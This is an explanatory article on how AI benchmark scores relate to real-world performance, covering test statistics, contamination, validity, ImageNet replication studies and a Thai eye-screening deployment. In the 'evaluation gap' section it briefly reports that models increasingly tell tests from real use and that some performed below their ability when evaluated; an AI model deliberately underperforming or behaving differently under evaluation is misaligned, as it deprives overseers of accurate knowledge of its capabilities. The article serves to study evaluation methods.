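# Judging AI systems by benchmarks and by real-world performance

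## What a benchmark score measures, and four ways of testing in use

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The best known is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each labeled with the object it shows. A system's score is the share of photographs it labels correctly. Other benchmarks consist of exam questions, programming tasks or passages to translate. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a new model.

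The habit of judging AI systems by benchmarks goes back to the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA, the American defence research agency, had funded AI projects on grand promises and needed a way to tell whether they were making progress. It gave researchers the same concrete problem and the same public data, then scored their results on data they had not seen. This works well for comparing research groups, but the winning system may not be useful in a clinic or on a road. People who need to know whether it will be have tried live competitions, bug bounties, field trials and figures from running products. A benchmark score provides narrower information than it appears to, and what these four methods can add depends on what it already provides.

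### The holdout method

The classic benchmark score comes from the holdout method. Researchers collect examples with known answers and split them at random into two parts. They train the model on one part, then freeze it and count its mistakes on the other, called the test set.

In symbols, let the test set hold n examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct answer yᵢ, and let the loss ℓ be 0 when the model f gets an example right and 1 when it gets it wrong. The test error is the average loss:

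test error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People want to know the expected error, which is the average loss over all the cases the same source could produce. If each test example is a random draw from that source, and nobody used the test examples in building f, then each term in the sum has the expected error as its expected value, and so does the average. This makes the average an unbiased estimate, which means that it may be too high or too low on a particular test set but is not systematically either.

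Freiesleben and Zezulka set out three conditions: the test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Testing on the training data violates the first condition, since a model can memorise the answers.

The requirement that training and test data come from the same source matters more than its usual brief mention suggests. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, point out that a model picks up correlations but cannot tell causes from coincidences. When the test data share a source with the training data, every coincidence reappears in the test and still helps the model. A model that has learned to spot cows by the grass under them will score well as long as the photographs come from the same pastures.

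### How much of a score is luck

Even when all the conditions hold, a score from a finite test set has some error. For a model with accuracy p on n independent examples, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy) is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that labels 76% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly has a standard error of √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0019, or about 0.19 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 75.6% to 76.4%.

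Suppose a second test set of the same size gives 66%. The standard error of the difference is about 0.29 points, and the gap is about 35 times that, which is too large to be due to chance. Researchers who collected new ImageNet test images saw drops of about this size and had to look for another cause.

Small benchmarks are much noisier. On 200 questions, the same 76% has a standard error of 3 points, so a model that scores 5 points lower may well be just as good on other questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often conflate: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Most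 people who read a league table want to know generalized accuracy. Its confidence intervals are wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. On a test of graduate-level science questions, NIST found pairs of language models that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### How a score and performance in use come apart

None of this arithmetic helps when the test cases differ from the real ones, or when the score counts the wrong thing.

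The simplest problem is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it handles in use. A speech recogniser that scores very well on recordings of newsreaders will do worse in a kitchen with the extractor fan running. A respectable average can also hide poor results for one group of people or one site. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects at least 25 cases in which benchmark results did not match usefulness, and several of them follow this pattern. Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for failures, so their collection has a selection effect (a distortion caused by who or what ends up in the data) and cannot show how common such failures are.

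Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data, as if a pupil had seen the exam paper beforehand. *Are We Learning Yet?*, a 2021 review of 107 survey papers by Liao, Taori and colleagues, reports that 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, an image benchmark, had duplicates in the training set, and that removing them cut model performance by as much as 14% in relative terms. The problem is worse with large language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text and can rarely be sure what it contains. Benchmarks built from public material, such as the coding test SWE-bench, are clearly at risk. Sculley and colleagues, most of whom work at the competition platform Kaggle, found that every major language model they tried contained detailed information about standard Kaggle test data. Their rule of thumb is to treat a test as leaked once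 anyone posts it online or sends it over a network to a model. This is strict, since running a test on a company's hosted model is then enough to spoil it, but it is hard to name a looser rule that would be safe.

Repeatedly tuning a system against the same test set can make its score misleading, even if nobody sees the answers. Suppose a team builds 100 equally accurate versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest on the test set. If luck varies independently from version to version, the winner's score will be about 2.5 standard errors above its true accuracy. That is half a percentage point on ImageNet and seven or eight points on the 200-question test. Textbooks warn against this kind of overfitting, but Liao and colleagues cite studies that found little or none on ImageNet, on several other heavily used test sets and in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Most of those studies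 concern classification, where a system picks one label from a list, and it is an open question how far the findings apply to other tasks.

A scoring rule is nearly always a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is not. Goodhart's law, which comes from economic policy, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A call centre that rewards short calls will get short calls, some of them short because the agent hung up. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, apply the law to AI tests with the help of an older classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who distinguish four mechanisms:

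- Regressional: picking the top score also picks the luckiest, as with the 100 versions above.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range and stops doing so at the extremes.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal share a cause, so pushing on the proxy leaves the goal where it was.
- Adversarial: someone games the measure on purpose.

A bad proxy can do harm even when nobody games it. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a health-care algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care, so too few Black patients got into the programme it served.

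Finally, a system's performance in use depends on the people and the workflow around it. A smoke alarm that detects smoke perfectly in the laboratory protects nobody if its owner has taken the battery out because cooking kept setting it off. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in a NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, that organisations often place AI models inside larger systems and workflows, which creates situations that benchmarks do not currently measure. Making the test set larger does not fix this, because the test still leaves out the user.

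### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists and educational testers had terms for these problems long before language models existed. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. External validity is whether a result holds for other people, places, data or times. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome that matters.

A written theory test for drivers can lack validity in three ways. If slow readers fail it even though they know the rules of the road, it has poor construct validity. If passing in one country is a poor guide to driving in another, it has poor external validity. And if people with top marks crash as often as people who barely passed, it lacks predictive validity, even if it measures knowledge of the rules well.

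Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws, which seems the more useful view. They write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. The inference that a model makes fewer errors on images like ImageNet's requires few assumptions beyond the holdout conditions. To infer that the model is better at recognising images, someone must also assume that ImageNet's photographs and categories represent the general task, and that other reasonable tests of the task would give consistent results.

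Benchmark builders often leave such assumptions unsupported. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers introducing language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Just over half the papers (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, and merely suggesting that the design better captured what users intend was enough to count. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. More than a quarter of the papers took at least some of their questions from sources chosen for convenience. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score there does not predict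 how well a model will handle more difficult numbers. The review omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

That review covers what authors wrote about their tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked how the tests behave by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each is supposed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. After dropping eight that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings, they compared the rankings from the remaining 48. If the labels describe what the benchmarks measure, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do.

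Safety tests often failed to meet the first expectation. Among tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were often near zero or negative. Capability tests did not show the expected separation, since reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with each other. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

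BBQ is a widely used bias test. In roughly the form its questions take, a passage says that a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A prejudiced model gets this wrong, but so does a model that reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning tests more closely than it tracks other bias tests. This matters to buyers because recent commercial releases often report BBQ as their only measure of bias.

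Weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad. "Bias" may simply be several different things, as the researchers say, and a general ability that raises all capability scores together could explain why reasoning and knowledge look alike. The study compares benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so it bears on construct validity but not on predictive validity, which has to be tested by observing the systems in use.

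### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the nearest thing to an official international view. It grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park and had guidance from more than 100 experts, though it does not bind the governments that nominated some of them. The report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. It gives three reasons: many benchmarks do not accurately measure the ability they name, systems that score well can still behave badly in real use, and no set of tests can anticipate every way of failing because people use these systems in so many ways.

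For the second reason, Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable original versions. They also cite a study in which a model's accuracy when working alone was a poor guide to how well a person and the model did together.

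Tests usually overstate how useful a system will be, because real work is messier than test questions. But they may understate the risk from dangerous abilities, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when evaluated. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, before the strongest current models appeared, but its argument does not depend on how capable any one model is.

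### Four ways of testing in use

A live competition is held at a set time, under set rules, on problems that are new to the entrants. Published test sets lose their novelty, but if the organisers of a competition write the problems for the occasion and keep them secret, no training data can contain the answers. Sculley and colleagues argue that such contests should be the gold standard for evaluating generative AI. They have an interest, as current or former Kaggle staff, but they openly describe how contests go wrong. In one contest, on detecting alien radio signals, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct label and left the timestamps in place, so entrants could work out the answers from the file dates.

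With a bug bounty, a company makes a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. These outsiders look for the worst case and adapt as they learn, whereas a test set yields an average. Bengio and colleagues point out that if red-teaming, in which an appointed group attacks a system to find its weaknesses, finds no flaws, that does not show that the risk is low, particularly when the group had little time or access. The same is true of a bounty that nobody claims.

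Field trials study a system in the setting where people are meant to use it, so factors such as nurses, timetables and bad lighting are part of the test. NIST has included field tests with human users in its ARIA evaluation programme. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the institute expects these tests to help reveal previously unknown effects, good and bad.

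A production metric is a number computed from a system's operation with real users, such as complaints per thousand orders or crashes per million miles. It can cover far more cases than any test set and show change over time. Rao and colleagues see monitoring after release as the way to check that a system works as expected under real conditions and to catch consequences nobody planned for. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they concluded that validated methods, and even a common terminology, are still at an early stage.

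In field trials and production metrics, differences between users can look like effects of the AI system, a problem that random assignment can fix. Suppose a shop offers an AI assistant to its customers, and those who use it buy more. The assistant may have helped, or keen shoppers may be more likely to try new features, which would be a selection effect. If the shop instead randomly chooses which customers are offered the assistant, the two groups differ only by chance in keenness, age, income and everything else, including things nobody thought to record. Any difference in buying beyond what chance allows is then the effect of offering the assistant.

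To estimate the effect of chance, we can use the formula from the ImageNet example, applied to each group. With 1,000 customers in each group and purchase rates of 24% with the assistant and 20% without it, the standard error of the difference is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000), or about 1.9 points. The four-point gap is a little over twice that, which is decent but not strong evidence.

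A medical field trial may randomly assign patients, or whole hospitals when staff could not easily switch between two ways of working. Software companies use the same design in an A/B test, which randomly gives some users a changed version of a product and compares their behaviour with that of the rest. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the people in the study and the outcome the organisers chose to measure. It cannot show that other hospitals would see the same effect. Even a well-run A/B test that counts clicks may not show whether users are more satisfied, because clicks can be a poor proxy for satisfaction.

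## ImageNet: what the replications showed

Outside researchers have probably checked ImageNet more than any other AI benchmark. They have built a second test set for it and tried its best models on medical and agricultural pictures. Two researchers also made a dataset designed to resemble it as little as possible. The models' accuracy on ImageNet mostly failed to carry over. Their ranking carried over much better, though not to every kind of picture.

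### Labels from a crowd

Jia Deng and colleagues, who published ImageNet in 2009, gathered candidate pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from image search engines. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select the pictures that showed each category. Several workers judged each picture, and it was included only if a convincing majority had selected it. The competition version has 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred kinds of dog, with roughly 1,000 training images each. Most published scores come from the validation set, which has 50 images per category.

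For each picture, a model scores how well every category fits. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures whose label is the highest-scoring category. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among the five highest-scoring categories.

In the 2012 competition, an eight-layer neural network called AlexNet beat the other entries by a wide margin. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), this ended a 25-year slump in interest and funding for AI research. It also gave researchers a method to follow, using graphics processors to train large convolutional networks, which scan an image for small patterns. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is 56.5%, and six years later the best model reached 83%.

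### A second test set

Researchers measured nearly all of that progress on the same 50,000 images, so some of it might have been overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by repeating ImageNet's collection process with new images. They took pictures from Flickr that were uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's and gave Mechanical Turk workers closely matching instructions. At least ten workers judged each picture. The workers saw the pictures in grids that also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the same people judged the new and the original ones.

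Recht and colleagues matched the new set to the old one by selection frequency, the share of workers who select a picture for its category. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that band. The finished test set had 10,000 images.

Every model did worse on it, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line fits the results closely:

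new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 60% on the old images should therefore score about 46.4% on the new ones, and a model that scores 80% should score about 68.6%, so a 20-point lead grows to about 22 points.

This slope is the main evidence against overfitting. Later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old test set. If tuning had produced part of their lead, the lead would shrink on fresh images and the slope would be below 1. Instead the lead grew a little, with a 95% confidence interval for the slope of 1.07 to 1.19. The order of the models hardly changed. CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that Recht and colleagues rebuilt in the same study, had an even steeper slope of 1.69. They acknowledge that the slope would not reveal overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount.

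The drop is too large to be chance, which leaves some difference between the old and new pictures as the likely cause. Recht and colleagues showed how little it takes by drawing three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr pictures:

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
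| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected pictures | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The spread is about 14 points, roughly the range among all the convolutional networks in the study that improved on AlexNet. Someone building a benchmark can apparently shift its scores by as much as several years of progress would, just by choosing which correctly labeled pictures to keep.

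### A bias in the matching

The matched set should have been as easy as the original, since its selection frequencies were if anything slightly higher. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that it was harder and explained why.

Their analogy uses two piles of coins, one rigged to always land heads and the other fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads all ten times. The kept coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, but over the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

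Judgements from ten workers are noisy. The Flickr pool contained many poor pictures, whereas Deng and colleagues had already filtered most of those out of ImageNet. When seven or eight of ten workers select a Flickr picture, it is fairly likely to be a mediocre picture that scored high by chance, while an ImageNet picture with the same score is more likely to be a good one that scored low by chance.

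Engstrom and colleagues give a simple model of the size of this effect. With n workers per picture, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the intended selection frequencies and the rest has those of the unfiltered pool. Here α and β describe the shape of the pool's distribution. With illustrative values of 2 for both and 10 for n, about 29% of the matched set is in effect unfiltered. More workers would have helped because the unfiltered share shrinks as n grows.

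Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they attribute 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop to the matching procedure, which leaves about 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. The slope falls to 1.01, give or take 0.09, so it no longer suggests that newer models handle new pictures better. The correction slightly weakens the case against overfitting but does not overturn it, because a one-point gain on the old images still corresponds to a gain of about one point on the new ones.

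The new pictures were harder, but people did almost as well on them as on the originals. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared five people with several models on both sets, accepting any correct label where a picture had more than one. Four of the people lost less than a percentage point on the new pictures and the fifth gained half a point, while three models lost between 5.3 and 8.4 points. Engstrom and colleagues explain how the harder pictures got in, but the models really are more sensitive to them than people are. A warehouse or a farm will have its own mix of easy and hard pictures, so a model's ImageNet accuracy of 76% is a poor guide to its accuracy there.

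### From ImageNet to practical tasks

Few buyers want ImageNet's labels. They usually take a model trained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own labelled pictures. They might expect the model with the best ImageNet score to give the best result.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* with 19 models, ranging from AlexNet to one that scored 83.4% on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each model on six sets of images collected for practical purposes: animals photographed by motion-triggered cameras, retinas of people screened for diabetic eye disease, proteins in cells, skin lesions, cassava leaves, and land seen from a satellite. They tried many training settings for each model and task and kept the best result, so careless training is unlikely to explain a poor score.

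Across all 19 models, those with higher ImageNet scores tended to get better results. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, ranged from 0.30 for retinal images to 0.77 for melanoma. But the weakest models account for much of this correlation. Among the 14 models above 70% ImageNet accuracy, the trend nearly vanishes for most tasks.

The slopes below come from straight lines fitted to the scores of those 14 models, all on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three columns show three of the models, with their ImageNet accuracy in brackets.

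| Task | Score | Slope | VGG-16 (73.4%) | ConvNeXt-tiny (82.5%) | EfficientNet B4 (83.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | Accuracy | 0.11 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 73.5 |
| Retinal images | Agreement with clinicians' grades | 0.01 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.1 |
| Protein images | F1, which balances misses and false alarms | 0.29 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| Melanoma | Area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks malignant above benign | 0.05 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 95.5 |
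| Cassava leaves | Accuracy | 0.02 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Satellite images | Accuracy | 0.00 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.7 |

A slope of 0.01 means that ten extra points on ImageNet go with an extra tenth of a point on the retinal task. Suppose a company that grades retinal photographs has a model with 73% on ImageNet and can pay more for one with 83%. If it switches, it should expect its retinal score to rise from, say, 92.5 to 92.6, a difference far too small to detect on the 732 photographs that Fang and colleagues used for testing. The slope is uncertain because it comes from only fourteen models, and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.09. Even at the top of that range, ten extra points on ImageNet would go with less than one extra point on the retinal task. These scores don't measure how well the model would do in a working eye clinic.

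EfficientNet B4 scores higher than ConvNeXt-tiny on ImageNet, by no more than a point. But ConvNeXt-tiny beats the much older VGG-16 on all six tasks, while EfficientNet B4 loses to VGG-16 on four of them.

Protein images look like an exception, with a slope of 0.29, but the models scatter widely around that line. With 14 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The protein correlation is 0.26, and the highest of the six, for melanoma, is 0.44.

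An easy task can hide a better network's advantage. Even a mediocre network reads handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Fang and colleagues anticipated this problem and took four of their tasks from Kaggle contests, where the leaderboards show what determined competitors achieved. In the retinal contest, the winning entry scored 93.6 on the hidden test data, while their best submissions scored 89.6, even after they had added extra data and larger images. One of those submissions was an Inception-ResNet v2. The winning team combined several models, one of which was also an Inception-ResNet v2 and scored 92.7 on its own. Different training therefore raised the same architecture's score by about three points.

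In the cassava contest, the winner got 89.5% from EfficientNet B4 and 89.4% from MobileNet, a much lighter network, but 91.3% by combining models. The study had no separate contest leaderboard for camera traps, but a model trained on a much larger web collection reached 83%, against 78.5% for the best of the 19 models. So accuracy on these tasks could still improve, but a better ImageNet architecture was a poor way to improve it. The objection that there was little room to improve does hold for satellite images, where most of the models were already above 99%.

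Fang and colleagues also tested whether models' average results on five of the tasks predicted their ranking on the sixth better than ImageNet did. For camera traps, the rank correlation was 0.93 using the average and 0.58 using ImageNet. For retinal images, it was 0.70 and 0.30. The two predictors performed about the same for proteins and melanoma. A buyer who cannot test models on their own pictures would still do better to look at results on several practical tasks than at ImageNet alone.

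### The same ranking on a very different dataset

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) came to a much more favourable view of ImageNet. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 images in each of 1,000 categories that ImageNet lacks. Software picked the images from a web crawl by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions of the categories. Nobody checked the labels, and many are wrong.

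Salaudeen and Hardt trained networks from six families on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet in 2012 to ConvNeXt in 2022. They tuned only a few settings, with the same options and budget for every network, to avoid adjusting the training until the order they expected appeared. The best network reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet. But the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and a straight line relating the two sets of scores explained 98% of the variation.

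In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) argues that model rankings replicate from one dataset to another but scores do not, and calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". For example, if a fifth of a test's labels were replaced at random, every model's accuracy would fall, but the better model should still come out ahead. The rebuilt ImageNet test set fits this thesis well, since accuracy fell by more than ten points while the order of the models barely changed.

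### Where the ranking stops carrying over

Fang and colleagues found rankings that did not carry over, which seems to contradict Hardt. The two studies used different training methods, models and kinds of pictures.

The difference in training is the least likely explanation. Salaudeen and Hardt trained models from scratch, whereas Fang and colleagues fine-tuned models that had all been trained on ImageNet first. Fang and colleagues cite a study of 500 convolutional architectures by Tuggener and colleagues (2021), in which ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor for models trained from scratch and a better one for fine-tuned models. This suggests that the shared start on ImageNet didn't even out the differences between models. Salaudeen and Hardt also tried fine-tuning, and the ranking stayed the same except for swaps between networks too close to separate. However, they tried it only on CIFAR-10,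 which also consists of web images.

The choice of models matters more. An order is easy to reproduce when it runs from AlexNet to networks that score nearly 30 points higher. Fang and colleagues' results show this effect, since their correlations were respectable across all 19 models but weakened among those scoring above 70%. However, ImageNot also preserved the order among its networks above 70%, such as VGG-19, DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152, so the wide range of scores cannot fully explain why the order was preserved.

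The best-supported explanation is the kind of picture in each dataset. Fang and colleagues ran their full procedure on CIFAR-10 as a check and found that results there correlated strongly with results on ImageNet. A 2019 study led by Kornblith had found the same on 12 datasets, all made up of pictures from the web. So similar methods gave a strong relationship on web images and a weak one on images collected for a specific purpose. Fang and colleagues suspect that a large model trained on enough of the web has already seen images similar to those in any web test set, but not images similar to microscope slides. This is still a conjecture, because images collected for a specific purpose differ from web photographs in several ways.

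The two findings are therefore compatible, but Hardt's thesis needs narrower wording. He also writes in his book that the better a model is on ImageNet, the better it is elsewhere. That is a fair summary for web photographs and for choosing between a network from 2012 and a modern one, but it is little help in choosing between two modern networks to grade retinal images.

### ImageNet as a measure of vision in general

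Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to the broader claim that progress on ImageNet amounts to progress in general visual understanding. Their title comes from a Sesame Street storybook in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a Carrot Room, a room for things you find on a wall, and a last door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

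A benchmark is a finite collection that particular people put together for particular reasons. Raji and colleagues argue that no such collection can represent a task as vague as visual understanding, which is an objection about construct validity. They do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to calling them "general".

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, found that ImageNet's noisy crowdsourced labeling caused the benchmark to diverge from the task it is meant to represent and left biases that the best models exploit. Part of the problem was that workers were told to say whether a picture contained a given object and ignore whatever else was there. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it might therefore be labeled only "desk", and a model that answers "computer" would be marked wrong.

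Hardt accepts much of the critics' case. The summary of his book lists their complaints: fixed test sets narrow research, reward gaming and give a skewed picture of what models can do, and results often fail to transfer to the real world. Quanta Magazine reported in October 2026 that he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", but he argues that they worked anyway. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' description of this research, presents benchmarks as the only thing that disciplines a field where people otherwise try whatever they like. It treats their success in producing reliable rankings, despite such heavy reuse, as a puzzle.

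This defence explains why researchers kept using ImageNet, but it does not really answer Raji and colleagues, because a test can identify the better of two methods without measuring anything general. The critics have the stronger case on the claim about general vision, and the retinal and cassava results support it better than the museum analogy does.

### Vision tests in 2026

General-purpose models now take a picture and a question together, so tests of vision have moved from naming objects to answering questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a recent example from Google, has 544 questions that people should find easy, 316 of them with an image. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

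The questions come in families of four that test the same skill with different details. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on each of 18 models and calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right. If c of the six are right, this chance is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A single wrong answer therefore lowers the score from 1 to 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of sixteen right answers out of sixteen.

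The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when all sixteen answers to a question had to be right. If mistakes were random, a model that scored 97% on a single try would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The actual figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Small differences on a single try can still become large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers had to be right.

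Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to sort the wrong answers, and it classified 73% as errors of visual perception. A second model classified 72% that way. A high share is expected because 58% of the questions have images, but both figures are well above 58%. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

Giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. People, unlike the models, did best on the vision questions.

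As with the rebuilt ImageNet, these scores depend on how the researchers filtered the questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if one of their trial models had got it wrong at least once, so the error rates do not apply to everyday use. They also dropped a family if fewer than three in four people could solve its original question. Even after that, individual people answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores on the full set. People worked without calculators or other aids, and some of their mistakes were slips. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone the same question repeatedly or test people on the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

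## Medical screening: eye clinics in Thailand and mammography in Sweden

Grading retinal photographs was one of the tasks on which a better ImageNet score made almost no difference, and one of the first medical tasks for which clinics tried deep learning. Google trained a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. The system found far more of the disease than the usual human graders did on stored photographs from Thailand, but it often gave no result when used in Thai clinics. A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening avoided several weaknesses of the Thai studies by comparing two randomly chosen groups and counting the cancers that were discovered after screening.

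### Google's system on stored photographs

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of whom practise in Bangkok. The health ministry set up a national screening programme in 2013 to reach at least 60% of diabetic patients in each region. It reached fewer than half each year, partly because it had too few trained people to grade the photographs.

Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, used photographs of 7,517 patients from the programme's archives to compare Google's system with 13 of the programme's own graders. There was one grader from each health region, and the group included ophthalmologists, nurses and technicians. The system flagged 96.8% of the cases serious enough to refer (its sensitivity) and cleared 95.6% of the rest (its specificity). The graders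 flagged 73.4% and cleared 98.0%. Out of 100 cases serious enough to refer, the system would miss about three and the graders about 27.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues left out 4,595 of the 29,943 images, about 15%, because the system, the grader or both classified them as too poor to grade. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the system's performance figures.

They also took a shortcut in deciding the right answers. Retinal specialists reviewed the images on which the system and the grader disagreed about serious disease. Where the two agreed, the researchers mostly accepted the shared answer, although both could have been wrong. They had specialists check a sample of these images and estimated what a full check would have shown. On this estimate, the system's sensitivity fell to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%. The system still did better than the graders, but it would miss 14 cases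 in 100 instead of three.

### Eleven clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system with patients. The visits took place over eight months, according to *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020). Beede worked for Google, which had little reason to exaggerate its own product's problems.

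Before the clinics had the system, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that an answer could take up to ten weeks. The system could in principle give one in under ten minutes.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its designers had set a quality threshold so that it would not grade an eye from a blurred or dark picture, but the clinics could not reliably meet it. Andrew Ng, in *From Proof of Concept to Production*, gives two examples from the study. Staff at some clinics took the pictures with the ceiling lights on, which lowered the quality. One nurse who could not get a single clean picture of a retina took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from the pair.

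American clinics also have trouble with image quality. In a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times more likely to be unusable than those from two eye clinics, according to MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*.

The system ran on remote computers, so a slow internet connection delayed everyone in the queue. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, or two to three minutes for a patient with one picture of each eye. A nurse who sees 24 patients an hour has two and a half minutes for each, so uploading alone could take all of that time. One nurse said people had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

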